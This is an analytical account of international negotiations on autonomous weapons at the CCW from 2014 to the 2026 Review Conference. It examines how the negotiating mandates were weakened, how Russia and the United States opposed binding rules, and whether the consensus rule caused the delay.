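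Reaching Critical Will suggested that the concept could become the basis for prohibiting weapons over which such control is impossible. Pakistan might have accepted that, since it wanted a prohibition, but the United States had told the meeting that it was premature to decide where the talks should lead.

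## Were the talks too slow and too weak, and what became of them?

On 16 May 2014, the last day of Simon-Michel's meeting, delegates disagreed about what should follow it. The Campaign wanted a Group of Governmental Experts and "weeks, not days" of work. Article 36 asked for a formal mandate. Pakistan wanted negotiations and "not just endless discussions". Switzerland suggested a more collective report instead of one written by the chair alone. Such a report would have carried more weight, but every delegation could have bargained over its wording, and the mention of a ban might have been cut.

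Russia saw no need to hurry, India was willing to accept the same mandate again, and the United States said it was too early to settle on any outcome. They had reasons for caution. Most delegations thought it too early to define the weapons, and a ban without a definition might have included defensive systems already in service, or applied to almost nothing. Some governments expected benefits from autonomy. Israel had argued that the machines might obey the law better than soldiers, in which case an early ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The critics thought delay was the greater risk, because a ban is easiest to agree on before armies have bought the weapons and come to depend on them.

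### Three years of informal meetings

The cautious governments got their way in November 2014. Most of the twenty speakers on the subject wanted the informal talks to continue in more depth, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons*, but Russia doubted whether they should continue at all. The chair, Henczel, proposed five days of talks with documentation and nobody objected, but the adopted text said "up to five days" and left out the documentation. Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, was to chair the 2015 meeting.

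In November 2015 the member states agreed to a third informal meeting. That meeting, in April 2016, recommended a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the member states created one in December 2016, in the first decision of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group was open to all parties and, as Digital Watch notes, was meant to build on the three informal meetings. It first met in November 2017. A session planned for that August had been cancelled because of unpaid contributions from member states.

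The informal meetings had some lasting influence. Under its December 2021 mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2022), the GGE still had to adhere to the recommendations agreed in 2016.

### How the critics' tone changed

Campaigners were still fairly patient in 2014. On 14 November, in *Talks on Killer Robots to Continue*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the decision to continue the talks and took the broad support for it as a sign that "doing nothing" was no longer an option. Human Rights Watch (2014) called for greater urgency the same day, quoting Wareham's warning that "the technology is moving faster than the international response". She worked for both organisations, so the difference was one of emphasis.

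By October 2015 the Campaign was complaining that the CCW was "aiming too low and going too slow". It was also dissatisfied with the GGE it had asked for, and in 2018 it criticised the consensus rule. After one GGE session, Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blamed those two countries for most of the difficulty in agreeing an outcome. Both had objected to references to human control as a critical issue. At the Review Conference of December 2021, states told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, wrote that the mandate fell "shockingly short".

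The ICRC changed its position more slowly. In 2014 it advised governments to keep talking and to study the weapons they already had. Since 2021 it has asked for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and limit the rest. The ICRC does not belong to the Campaign, so its change of position is stronger evidence than another protest from the campaigners that discussion alone was no longer enough.

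### Towards the 2026 Review Conference

The GGE's work became more concrete with the 2023 mandate for "elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session.

Support for using this text grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

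The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes the weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Under the report, states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. It also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These details come from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

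Critics thought the GGE had given up too much to reach agreement. In a working paper, the ICRC said governments had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but said the text left room for a stronger decision in November.

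Governments then put forward different plans for the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol drafted within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their October proposal, which named no specific prohibitions and left those to the negotiators. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested taking two years. The United States wanted a non-binding document.

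| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could update as technology and military practice changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that the proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia objected mainly to the timing. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to say that the time had come for restrictions or bans, in remarks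 repeated by EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The United States had used the same word in May 2014.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which can pass resolutions by majority, voted on one urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

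The vote shows how isolated the opponents were, but it overstates support for a treaty. The resolution referred to an "instrument", which need not be binding. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the votes in favour must have come from countries outside it.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

On the conference's first morning, Russia opposed letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the talks. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported the dispute that day. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and much of the work moved into informal, closed meetings. Informal talks had served campaigners better in 2014, when they could speak in the sessions.

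Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund, and favours a treaty. He writes that earlier in the week a clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening brackets marking disagreement surrounded all its operative parts. By his account, a new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, because the CCW is already a framework treaty.

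The supporters of a treaty then made several concessions. They dropped the word "framework", then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

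日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version of the final document, confirms that the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The GGE is to set out how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and consider whether that law needs to be developed further. In its 2028 report to the member states, it must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

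The loss of "negotiate" left Russia and the United States free to say that they had never agreed to make law, but the new mandate was still stronger than earlier ones. The 2021 mandate already included "elaborate, by consensus", but applied it only to "possible measures". The 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. Løvold concludes that the two powers "got what they had sought", but this is only partly true of the United States, which had wanted the instrument to be expressly non-binding and had proposed a final report in 2031.

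### How people received the outcome

The chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the agreement showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

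Campaigners were harsher. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the decision "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

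The ICRC had praised a 2014 meeting for improving understanding, but after a conference twelve years later, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It still saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate with no specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". The adopted mandate fits that description. Nearly 100 countries had supported binding rules, and any of them that belonged to the CCW could have blocked the weaker text, as Russia had blocked the stronger one. None did, evidently because they preferred two more years of drafting to a conference with no result.

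### Did the informal format cause the delay?

The informal format did slow the talks. The three meetings provided at most fourteen days of discussion between 2014 and 2016, and none could commit a government to anything. If states had agreed to the GGE that ICRAC requested in 2013, the eleven principles of 2018 and 2019 might have come a few years earlier. Those years mattered to anyone who wanted a ban before armies used the weapons. By November 2026, Reuters was reporting growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

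But the GGE has existed for far longer than the informal meetings lasted. Almost nine years passed between its first session and the 2026 Review Conference, and it still has no negotiating mandate. The informal format can explain perhaps three of the twelve years since the first meeting, and only if governments would have accepted a GGE from the start. That is doubtful, since Russia questioned in November 2014 whether to hold any more talks.

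The formal format also gave opponents more control over the text. In 2014 Simon-Michel could mention a ban in his report even though only five states had called for one. In 2026 a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons disappeared from the text because the GGE had to adopt its report by consensus. A stronger format in 2014 would have caused this problem sooner and might have made the first report blander.

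The delay came mainly from the consensus rule combined with the determined opposition of the United States and Russia to binding rules. Consensus alone doesn't explain the failure, because the protocol on explosive remnants of war took government experts only two years under the same practice, when they did not face such opposition. That opposition could stop a treaty in the CCW, although it could not stop a resolution in the First Committee. A different kind of meeting in May 2014 would have changed neither the consensus rule nor the two governments' opposition.

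The majority may not have used all the means it had. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the states ready to negotiate. That was slightly more than half of the 128 parties, enough to call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8. But the 66 had declared only that they were ready to negotiate, and the conference would have to adopt the protocol without a vote, as the original convention was adopted. A majority could therefore start the process, but to finish it over an objection it would also have to adopt majority voting, as Rosert argues it should.

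### The case for keeping the military powers in the room

Supporters of the CCW think rules on autonomous weapons are of little use unless the countries that build these weapons take part. Japan made this argument in a 2024 submission to the UN. It said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. It argued that rules would work only if all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology, agreed to them. 日本時事新聞 defends this position on grounds of national interest, arguing that a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

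The talks have produced some evidence for this view. The GGE adopted its September 2026 report by consensus, so neither Russia nor the United States blocked the statement that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine. A treaty written without them could be much stricter, but it would not record their agreement even to that.

But consensus does not guarantee that the military powers will accept the rules. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can let one pass and then stay out. In May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can therefore avoid being bound by it without using a veto. The veto lets them stop other states from adopting the treaty within the CCW, where it would carry the convention's authority and put pressure on countries that refused to join.

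Other states can still make the rule elsewhere, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks those who are serious about regulation now have no other choice, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to consider it. For now, the work continues in Geneva, where the GGE next meets on 1 March 2027. Any member can block its recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding.
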